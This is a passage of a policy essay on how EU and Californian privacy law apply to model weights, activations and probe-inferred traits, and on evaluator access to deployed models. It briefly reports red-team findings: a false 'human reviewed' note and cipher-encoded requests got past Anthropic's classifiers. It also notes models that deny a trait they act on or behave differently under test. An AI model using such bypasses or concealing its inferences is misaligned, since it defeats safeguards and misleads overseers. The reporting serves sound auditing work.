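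On this argument, a model's legal status depends on the state of research. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its emails, find that no known attack recovers anything, and publish the weights as anonymous. If researchers release a steering method a year later that extracts clients' phone numbers in an afternoon, the means reasonably likely to be used to identify people have changed, even though the weights have not. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, anonymous data becomes personal again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and the firm is then accountable for how it processes the data. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment.

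The law firm could not recall copies that others had downloaded, even if it stopped using its own. Each organisation that used a downloaded copy would have its own duties. According to the EDPB's opinion, a company that deploys somebody else's model should make an appropriate check that the developer trained it lawfully, with a more detailed check for riskier uses.

This rule gives developers a reason not to publish extraction tools. Publishing one helps outsiders test whether a model is safe, but it also makes the attack easier, which makes it harder to call the model anonymous. Keeping the tool secret does not avoid the problem entirely, since the developer's own means count too. The test also requires regulators to consider foreseeable technological developments, so it would be risky to rely on an attack being slightly too difficult today.

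### Two copyright rulings on storage

Courts have considered whether weights store training data, but in copyright cases. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025), a regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had produced recognisable lyrics, and the court held that the lyrics were reproduced in the weights even if represented there only as probabilities. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store or reproduce them.

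The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the model had output particular texts, while the London court found that the weights held no copies. Both are first-instance decisions, and neither settles what counts as personal data. The GDPR protects a bare fact such as a date of birth if it relates to an identifiable person, but copyright does not. The test under the GDPR is also what someone could obtain from the weights, rather than whether the weights amount to a copy. *GEMA* is still useful to someone like Maria Keller because the Munich court accepted a model's output as proof of what its weights contain.

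### Requests to erase data from weights

If the weights contain Maria Keller's phone number and the EDPB's view is right, her rights may extend to the model itself. But the right to erasure applies only under certain conditions. Many developers justify training by claiming a legitimate interest, a legal basis that requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. According to the EDPB, those people then have a right to object. If an objection succeeds, the developer normally has to erase the data.

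The law does not specify which technical method counts as erasure. A filter that blocks the phone number in answers would satisfy Hamburg's approach, but anyone who could read the weights could still recover the number. Editing the model might not remove it either. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB accepts that a regulator could order the developer to delete the model, if that is proportionate. Deletion would be hard to justify for one phone number in a large general-purpose model, but easier for a small model that a clinic had fine-tuned on patients' messages without a legal basis.

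### Activations

No court seems to have ruled on whether activations are personal data. The closest guidance is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The agency replaced their names with codes, kept the key linking the two, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

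The Court held that such pseudonymised data is not personal data for every person in every case. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the writers, the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte but still personal data for the agency. The agency still had to tell the writers that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected them and depended on whether the agency itself could identify the writers. The Court also held that a person's opinions necessarily relate to that person. The parties later withdrew the case, as Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* (2025) notes, so the ruling stands.

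A chatbot operator is in much the same position as the agency. It usually has the account records, and with the model's weights it can turn a complete activation log back into text. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion, information can relate to a person even in a form that only machines can read, so storing the conversation as numbers does not change the operator's position. Nikolaou and colleagues are therefore broadly right, in the case of an operator, that activations deserve the same legal treatment as text. A user could ask for a copy of her activations, but a file of several million numbers would probably not be enough, because the GDPR requires companies to answer in an intelligible form.

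Whether an outside evaluator must treat data as personal depends partly on who controls the work. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, an agency that analyses a retailer's customer records on the retailer's instructions must treat them as personal data whenever the retailer could identify the customers. A research institute that receives a hospital's records and decides for itself how to study them can instead assess from its own perspective whether they are personal data. The table applies these rules to activations from which the operator has removed names and account numbers.

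| Holder | Whose means of identification count | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with the weights and account records | The operator's | Personal data |
| Evaluator working on the operator's instructions | The operator's | Personal data, even if the evaluator can identify nobody |
| Independent evaluator with a full log from an open-weight model | The evaluator's | Personal data if the recovered text would identify someone |
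| Independent evaluator with a few probe scores and no weights | The evaluator's | Possibly anonymous |

An independent evaluator without the weights cannot assume that a full log is anonymous. If it can query the model and record the activations, it could train an inverter, as Dong and colleagues did. The EDPB also considers means of re-identification that the evaluator could obtain from others. In one of its examples, data does not count as anonymous for a company that lacks the skill to re-identify people but could easily hire someone who has it.

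A contract in which the evaluator promises not to reconstruct conversations would not solve this by itself. The EDPB generally assumes that people will obey a law prohibiting a method of identification, unless there is evidence that they won't. It does not treat a contractual ban the same way, because the parties can change or ignore it, and says that such terms should only complement technical measures. The operator would have a stronger case for anonymity if it gave the evaluator scores rather than activations. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the operator must still tell users who will receive their data, whether or not it counts as personal data for the evaluator.

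The log may also contain data about people who never used the chatbot. A user's message about her daughter's chemotherapy relates to the daughter, who has rights of her own but will probably never learn that the log exists.

### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EDPB's draft guidelines are stricter, also treating data as personal for the sender if the sender is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the person. The proposal would therefore have made it easier for an evaluator without the weights to treat activations as anonymous, even if it might share them with someone who had the weights.

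Member states and data protection regulators opposed the change, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position would keep the existing definition, which remains in force for now, and add standards for pseudonymisation. It would also allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. Negotiations on the final text can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had apparently not done by early December 2026. The privacy group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament proposed to the data protection and online privacy rules (*Ranking*, 2026).

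### Inferred traits

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The four traits that TalkTuner estimates (age, gender, education and income) are not on the list, so they are ordinary personal data. A probe for depression would produce health data, which gets the extra protection.

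Information about a trait can be special-category data even if the person never disclosed the trait. In Case C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian ethics authority required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, which it would publish online. The declaration would have named his spouse or partner, and a reader could have deduced his sexual orientation from the name. The Court of Justice ruled that publishing such information counts as processing special-category data. A probe that infers a user's religion from activations does something similar, and it also makes the inferred trait explicit.

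The ruling raises a harder problem for the activations themselves, because if any data that could reveal an illness counted as health data, nearly every chatbot conversation might qualify. The Court has not set a clear limit on how easy it must be to deduce the illness. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. The EDPB repeats this rule in its opinion on AI models. An operator that saved activations from a million conversations could hardly argue that none of them concerned anyone's health, and sorting out the sensitive ones would require a tool that detected health information.

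### Wrong inferences

A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data, since the right to correct inaccurate data would otherwise make little sense. The Court stated in the Meta case that the prohibition on processing special categories of data applies whether or not the information is correct. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it held that orders for medicines were health data even though the customers might have been buying them for someone else. By the same reasoning, an operator that flags a user as likely to be ill is probably processing health data, even if two in three flagged users are healthy.

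The legal effect of errors depends on whether the holder already knows who the person is. The EDPB's draft guidelines assess a re-identification method by whether its results are accurate and precise enough to single someone out. One of their tests for anonymity is that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data, as William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* explains. A verbalizer that invents names and places is poor at identifying the author of an anonymous message, so its unreliability supports a claim of anonymity. If the operator already knows the user and stores the same invented details in her profile, they are inaccurate personal data about her.

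Correcting inferences may be difficult. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT had given false information about a person. According to *Generative AI and data protection*, OpenAI neither corrected the information nor answered a request to know what data it had processed. A company that uses a probe could argue that a score of 0.82 for "retired" accurately records what the probe calculated. That argument is weaker if the company treats the user as retired, because it is then using the score as a fact about her.

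### Inferences that nobody writes down

The GDPR applies to automated processing whether or not a company stores the result. An operator that uses a probe to estimate a user's income and choose an advertisement has processed personal data, even if it then deletes the estimate. It needs a legal basis and must inform the user. But a user who later asks for her data will not receive the deleted estimate.

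Stricter rules apply when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An operator that sold health scores to an insurer could therefore fall under these rules even if the insurer formally made the final choice.

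The law is least clear when no tool reads the trait. Suppose a model forms a low estimate of a user's status and, like Chen and colleagues' chatbot, denies that direct flights exist. The estimate would relate to the user through its effect, because she would get a worse answer, but nobody at the company would know it existed. To disclose it, the company would have to run a probe on her conversation, which would create a readable record of her supposed income. An access request probably does not require this. The user might do better to challenge the answer as unfair or discriminatory than to request the estimate that caused it.

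### A comparison with California

The California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of the consumer's characteristics, such as preferences, behaviour or intelligence. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see inferences a business generated internally, even those based on public information. A stored probe score for a user's income would probably qualify, but a score used for one answer and then discarded might not be part of a profile.

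An amendment to California's privacy law, in force since January 2025, adds that personal information can exist in AI systems that are "capable of outputting" it. The state has therefore rejected the idea that a model can never contain personal information. The wording fits data that a model writes out, including when steered, better than a trait that only a probe can detect.

The Californian rights are narrower in other ways. The right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so it may not apply to inferences the business made or data it took from other websites. The law also excludes much information that is lawfully public, while the GDPR has no general exception for it. If Maria Keller had posted her phone number on her own website and a model had memorized it from there, she could probably invoke the GDPR against a developer in the EU, but might have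 no claim under the Californian law.

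## Who should have access to the internals of deployed models

Data protection law sets out a company's duties to people whose data it holds, but not who should have access to its models. Outside evaluators can answer most of their questions using the model's weights and prompts they write themselves, without exposing users. Decisions about access are harder when evaluators want to study how a model treats real people. Developers gave outsiders much more access during 2026, although the published terms deal more with trade secrets than with users' conversations.

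### Five kinds of internal access

A person can hold one of the following without the others, and they expose different people.

| What someone can see | Whose data it may expose | A reason to want it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training-data subjects, as far as the model memorized their data | Steering, fine-tuning and tests that use gradients |
| Activations on test prompts | The same people, and anyone the prompts describe | Finding out how the model represents a trait |
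| Activations on live traffic | Users and the people they write about | Detecting misuse and checking behaviour in real use |
| Feature dictionary with example passages | The writers and subjects of the passages | Working out what a feature responds to |
| Training data | Everyone in it, memorized or not | Checking whether a suspected leak is real |

Of the five, training data reveals the most about the people in it, because it contains all of the text, while the weights can hold only a small fraction. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's own products among the sources of the company's training data, so an evaluator who opens that data could come across users' old conversations.

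Some internals pose a greater privacy risk together than separately. Someone with both the weights and a log of activations can usually recover what users typed. A feature dictionary without its example passages is just a list of directions, so a host can often share the dictionary and withhold the passages. An agreement that grants "access to internals" without naming the components could therefore expose no one's data or nearly everyone's.

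### The argument for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need white-box access because sending prompts shows how a model behaves on those prompts but little about how it behaves on others. For example, Karvonen and colleagues' test models treated every user as being of one gender but gave answers denying any knowledge of the user's gender, so an auditor who only asked them would have been reassured.

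The privacy objection to giving evaluators access is that a tool that gets past a model's denial can also get past its refusal to give out someone's address. But an evaluator who writes the prompts can extract only what the model has memorized, and it is better for an evaluator to find a leak than for an attacker to find it. For example, steering with UniLeak revealed email addresses that every other method missed.

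Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access makes tests stronger. Gradients show an auditor how to change a prompt to make the model fail, which is much faster than trying changes at random, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. For privacy tests, the advantage is often smaller than it appears. Verbalizers often do no better than a model that reads the text, and nobody has shown convincingly that probes improve membership tests on language models. It seems fair to ask evaluators what they could not learn from outputs alone. But a company could use this requirement to refuse access unfairly, since nobody can prove in advance what an untried test would find.

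*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, 2023) proposes a reasonable compromise called "minimally sufficient access". Bucknall and Trager examined the access that published safety studies had relied on and interviewed researchers about what they needed. Limited access often held research back, but needs varied greatly between projects. They therefore recommend research interfaces that let a developer give each project the access it needs. For example, a researcher studying how a model represents grammar would get activations on test prompts but no user data.

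Another argument for outside access is that developers have an interest in finding their own models safe, so outsiders should be able to check. But each outsider with access is another place from which data can leak. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reported two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that the attackers saw no sensitive information in either case. An evaluator that works on the developer's own computers has less data for attackers to steal than one that keeps copies.

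Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as restricted interfaces, secure rooms and contracts, to prevent audits from leaking information. These measures work for weights and trade secrets, which are safe as long as nobody takes them away. They do less for a user whose message about a divorce appears on an analyst's screen, because the analyst reading it is a harm even if the message never leaves the secure room. Protecting users also requires limits on what the analyst can display.

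None of these arguments requires access to activations from live traffic. An evaluator might want those activations because test prompts may not resemble real use, or because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. To investigate either possibility, the evaluator could often use totals like those Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published on suspected tests, provided someone the evaluator trusts has checked how the developer produced them.

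### Staff and probes on live traffic

The operator's own staff can usually see more than any outsider. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the tool hides individual users behind group summaries. According to an Anthropic help page, the company uses a separate version to improve its safety systems, and staff can link those results to individual accounts under strict access controls, since safety work often requires finding the account. Users' privacy depends on who may run each version and for what purpose.

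Probes make this problem worse because an employee can easily change what they detect. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights and one constant, which take up about 8 kilobytes. An employee could replace a probe that detects hacking with one that detects income without changing the model or slowing the service. Users and outside evaluators would not notice, and a policy that only restricts who can read conversations would not apply.

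An operator could prevent this by keeping a register of every probe that runs on live traffic, with its purpose, who sees its scores and how long they are kept. Someone outside the team would have to approve any change. The register would work less well for a feature dictionary, which in effect adds thousands of probes at once, and whose labels are a poor guide to what the features reveal. Huang and colleagues found that concepts labelled with men's names revealed a user's gender.

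Even a probe with a legitimate purpose can cause staff to read innocent people's conversations. If one conversation in a thousand involves misuse, and a probe catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, 92% of the conversations it sends to staff will be innocent. A second automated check before anyone reads the text would reduce this share but would also miss some misuse.

Banning probes for sensitive traits would go too far, since a company may need such a probe to find out whether its model treats people unfairly. The probe could output only group totals. Monitoring for misuse requires identifying accounts, but not inferring anyone's income.

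### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have moved from testing models before release to working inside the companies. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. These tests carry little risk to users because an unreleased model has no public users. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. The people most likely to appear in that material are the developers' employees.

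In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR staff have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations comparable access to processes, systems and data.

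Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). These include customer data, privileged legal material and information about model architectures. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

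The customer-data category protects users from a report's readers rather than from the evaluators, and its inclusion suggests that evaluators may come across such data. Whether evaluators can open conversations or saved activations depends on what the internal risk team can open, so users learn little from a comparison with that team. Evaluators have a good reason to see logs when they investigate incidents. In an earlier case, according to IT之家, METR read thousands of log entries on a company laptop while investigating an attack that OpenAI models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI agent's log can include any files and messages the agent handled.

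METR's confidentiality rules would be easy to extend to users' data. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). Only the researchers who evaluate a model can see what it writes. The rules mainly cover unreleased models, relationships with developers and policy work, and do not mention the developers' users. METR could restrict users' conversations in the same way, letting only people investigating a particular incident read the logs.

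Anthropic works with SecureBio and Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Payment could affect privacy findings as well as safety findings, since a paid evaluator may hesitate to report that its client keeps too much data.

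Confidentiality terms have been contentious. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought strict control over what outside evaluators published until at least early October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knows choose what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from firms still unfamiliar with its models. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details rather than requiring approval of the entire report, and that reviewers may disclose large cuts. One proposal under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators.

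A company could cite users' privacy to remove a finding that embarrasses it. For example, an evaluator might report that a model gives worse financial advice to people it classifies as poor. This finding contains no customer data if it rests on totals from thousands of users. The right to comment on redactions therefore matters for privacy audits, because it lets an evaluator object to such a removal.

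OpenAI has since made its own agreements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire builds the kind of probes and feature dictionaries that can reveal users' traits, so its scope should explicitly include or exclude live traffic.

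### Government evaluators

Governments have obtained useful results, apparently without access to users' data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers received early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, models with and without protection, internal documents and scores from the classifiers that detect misuse. The account does not mention user data, weights or activations.

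Testers who had deeper access than ordinary customers found that a false note claiming a human had reviewed a request could get it past Anthropic's classifiers. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers and built an attack that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. This kind of access doesn't expose users' data. Studying what a model represents internally would still require access to its activations, but test prompts could supply them.

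Under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), signatories are expected to give teams evaluating their most capable models access, where appropriate, to activations, gradients, the model's raw scores for each token, and relevant training data. Evaluators would normally compute the activations from their own prompts, so the training data is more likely to expose people. An evaluator looking for memorized phone numbers might need to check candidates against that data. The developer could run the search and return only the matches, so the evaluator would not need to hold the whole dataset.

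A US discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A final text would have to specify whether those evaluators could open conversations, query live activations or only run their own tests.

Government access to users' conversations calls for particularly strict limits because a government that misreads a user can investigate, prosecute or deport her, whereas a company can close her account or give her worse answers. If government inspectors could run probes on live traffic to assess safety, other agencies might ask them to look for tax evasion or political views. The law could forbid evaluators from receiving results about named users or passing users' data to other agencies. Government evaluators are still valuable for testing models because a government, unlike a contractor,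 can compel a reluctant company to cooperate.

### Academic researchers

The most fully documented arrangement involving real users is a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations. The researchers received percentages and descriptions of groups of conversations, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic excluded customers on its Team, Enterprise and API plans. It could review the results for accuracy, privacy, information that could aid misuse, and its own confidential information, but had no other say in what the researchers published. Its staff checked every description before release and removed or altered 1.8% to 3.3% of them, mainly because they described ways around Anthropic's safeguards.

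This protection slowed the research. Researchers could not keep revising their questions on real data, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic also calls the pilot resource-intensive and has not decided how far to expand it. Anthropic already knew and trusted all three groups. That was sensible for a trial, but if the company continues to choose who gets access, researchers may avoid questions it would dislike. An independent panel could choose the projects instead, and the company could object only on privacy or security grounds.

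Extending the same arrangement to activations would make requests harder to review. Reviewers can judge whether a question such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" is too intrusive, but they cannot do that with a list of 4,096 numbers. A researcher could submit a direction labelled "politeness" that detects illness. The host could prevent this by training the probe on the researcher's labelled examples, then testing it on public conversations to see what it picks out. The host would still need to limit the number of probes, because enough scores for the same token can reveal its whole activation.

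The table compares the arrangements for which a company has described its terms.

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Users' data | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, roughly like the risk team | Depends on what the risk team can open | No veto, but redactions in fixed categories |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever each agreed scope covers | Depends on the scope | OpenAI can redact secrets and request delays |
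| US and UK government testers at Anthropic | Safeguards, model versions, documents and classifier scores | Not mentioned | A separate agreement with each body |
| Academic pilot at Anthropic | Group descriptions and percentages | Analysed, but not shown to researchers | Review limited to four subjects |

### Users who want to see their own estimates

A user has a better claim than any evaluator to see what a model infers about her, and TalkTuner shows that a chatbot can display these inferences. She needs a readable answer and a way to correct it, not the weights or a file of activations. The operator could compute the inferences when she asks and then discard them to avoid keeping a permanent record.

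Some risks remain even when people see only their own data. A parent or partner who opens a user's account could read an estimate of her sexuality, even if she had never told anyone about it. If the display used a verbalizer, it might also reveal an operator's hidden instructions, because activations on a user's message can carry information from the text before it. The verbalizer's output might also include a made-up statement that appears as the model's opinion of her.

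Users probably should not see every score that an operator computes. Anthropic reports that classifier scores helped the government testers refine their attacks, and such scores would also help anyone trying to evade a misuse monitor. An operator can show a user that the model represents her as a retired man without showing how close her last message came to triggering an alarm. If the operator closes her account because of an alarm, however, she needs enough information to challenge the decision.

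### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone permanent white-box access. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, but a developer that finds its open model leaks personal data cannot recall the copies. The decision to publish therefore has to account for extraction tools that do not exist yet. Withholding a feature dictionary would give little protection, because people with the weights can train another one.

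The permanent risk from open weights falls on training-data subjects, since the weights contain no record of what later users type. Someone who runs an open model on her own computer has more privacy than she would with a hosted chatbot, because no operator can read her activations. But an employer or a clinic that offers an open model to other people becomes an operator with access to all of their live activations. It can also use published probes and dictionaries, but it lacks the security staff and outside evaluators that a large developer has.

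A developer that wants outside scrutiny can start with hosted access and publish the weights later. During that period, researchers could search for memorized data through approved experiments, and the developer could still correct what they found or retrain the model. Waiting would delay research that hosted access does not allow, and it would not prove the model safe. But it keeps the choice open, because a developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them.

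### Auditing a model for differences by inferred income

An evaluator testing whether a deployed chatbot gives worse answers to users it takes to be poor might check whether it leaves out direct flights, as in Chen and colleagues' example, but should also test more serious subjects. Anthropic says the Stanford group in its pilot found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, and that people were most likely to bring such tasks when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

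The simplest design uses pairs of invented prompts that differ only in a clue about income, such as the writer's job. It needs no internal access and exposes no users. Suppose the model leaves out direct flights in 10% of answers to apparently rich users and 15% of answers to apparently poor ones. The number of prompts needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

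(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

An evaluator could run that many prompts in an afternoon. The choice of clue matters more than the number of prompts. If the prompt asks for the "cheapest" trip, an answer with only connecting flights may be what the user wants. Budget terms also rarely changed the predicted status in the August 2026 analysis of wording, so a finding of no difference might mean that the model never classified the writer as poor.

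White-box access solves both problems, and it exposes no users if the evaluator runs the model on the same invented prompts. A probe can check that the clue changed the model's estimate. Steering can change the estimate without changing the text, so if the answers get worse, the request itself cannot be the cause. The evaluator should keep the steering within the range the probe shows on ordinary prompts and compare its effect with that of random directions of the same strength.

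Invented prompts cannot show how often the problem occurs in practice. For that, the operator could run the probe on real traffic and count missing flights among users with low and high estimates, releasing only the totals. But such a count can suggest unfair treatment where there is none. Suppose 40% of users with low estimates ask for the cheapest option and 10% of those with high estimates do. If the model omits direct flights from 30% of answers to such requests and 8% of all others, whoever asks, the totals are

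low: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 8% = 16.8%

high: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 8% = 10.2%

The 6.6-point gap comes entirely from what people asked for. Probe errors can also hide a real difference. If the true rates were 15% and 10% and the two groups were the same size, mislabelling a fifth of each group would shrink the gap from five points to three.

A better design uses real questions from users. The operator generates two new answers to each question inside its own systems, with the estimate steered low for one and high for the other, and an automated grader records whether each answer mentions direct flights. Because both answers respond to the same question, differences in what rich and poor users ask don't affect the comparison. The operator deletes the new answers and gives the evaluator only the counts. It still needs a legal basis for processing users' messages for a new purpose, and ideally it would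 use conversations from people who agreed to research.

Differential privacy barely reduces accuracy here because the question is fixed in advance. Suppose the operator uses one conversation from each of 10,000 users and publishes how many have flights missing from both answers, from neither, from only the low-estimate answer, and from only the high-estimate one. Each user affects one count by one, so at ε = 1 the standard method changes each count by about 1 on average. If the model omits flights from 1,500 answers with a low estimate and 1,000 with a high one, that noise is far too small to hide the difference.

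The evaluator could also have a language model read the conversations and judge each user's income, as in Anthropic's pilot. Anthropic warns that Claude will give a judgement even when a conversation offers no basis for one. In its example, a study of attitudes to running, Claude might treat a request for book recommendations as a sign that the user dislikes exercise. So the question would need a "cannot tell" option. This method would also measure what the model reading the conversations infers about the user, which may differ from the estimate that affects the chatbot's answers.

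| Design | What it can show | Exposure of real users |
|---|---|---|
| Invented prompts, outputs only | Whether clues about income change the answers | None |
| Invented prompts with a probe and steering | Whether the model's estimate causes the change | None |
| Totals from live traffic | Whether the two groups now get different answers | The operator analyses conversations, and the evaluator sees totals |
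| Replay of real questions | How often the estimate would change answers in real use | The same |
| Full log of text and activations | Almost anything, including problems nobody expected | The evaluator can read about every user and the people they mention |

The full log's one advantage is that the evaluator might notice something the counts were not designed to find, such as a condescending tone. A few hundred conversations from volunteers would serve this purpose while exposing much less private information than a log of everyone's. Volunteers could also report their actual income, which is needed to test whether poorer people get worse answers. The other designs test only how the chatbot treats people it classifies as poor, and it will be wrong about some of them.
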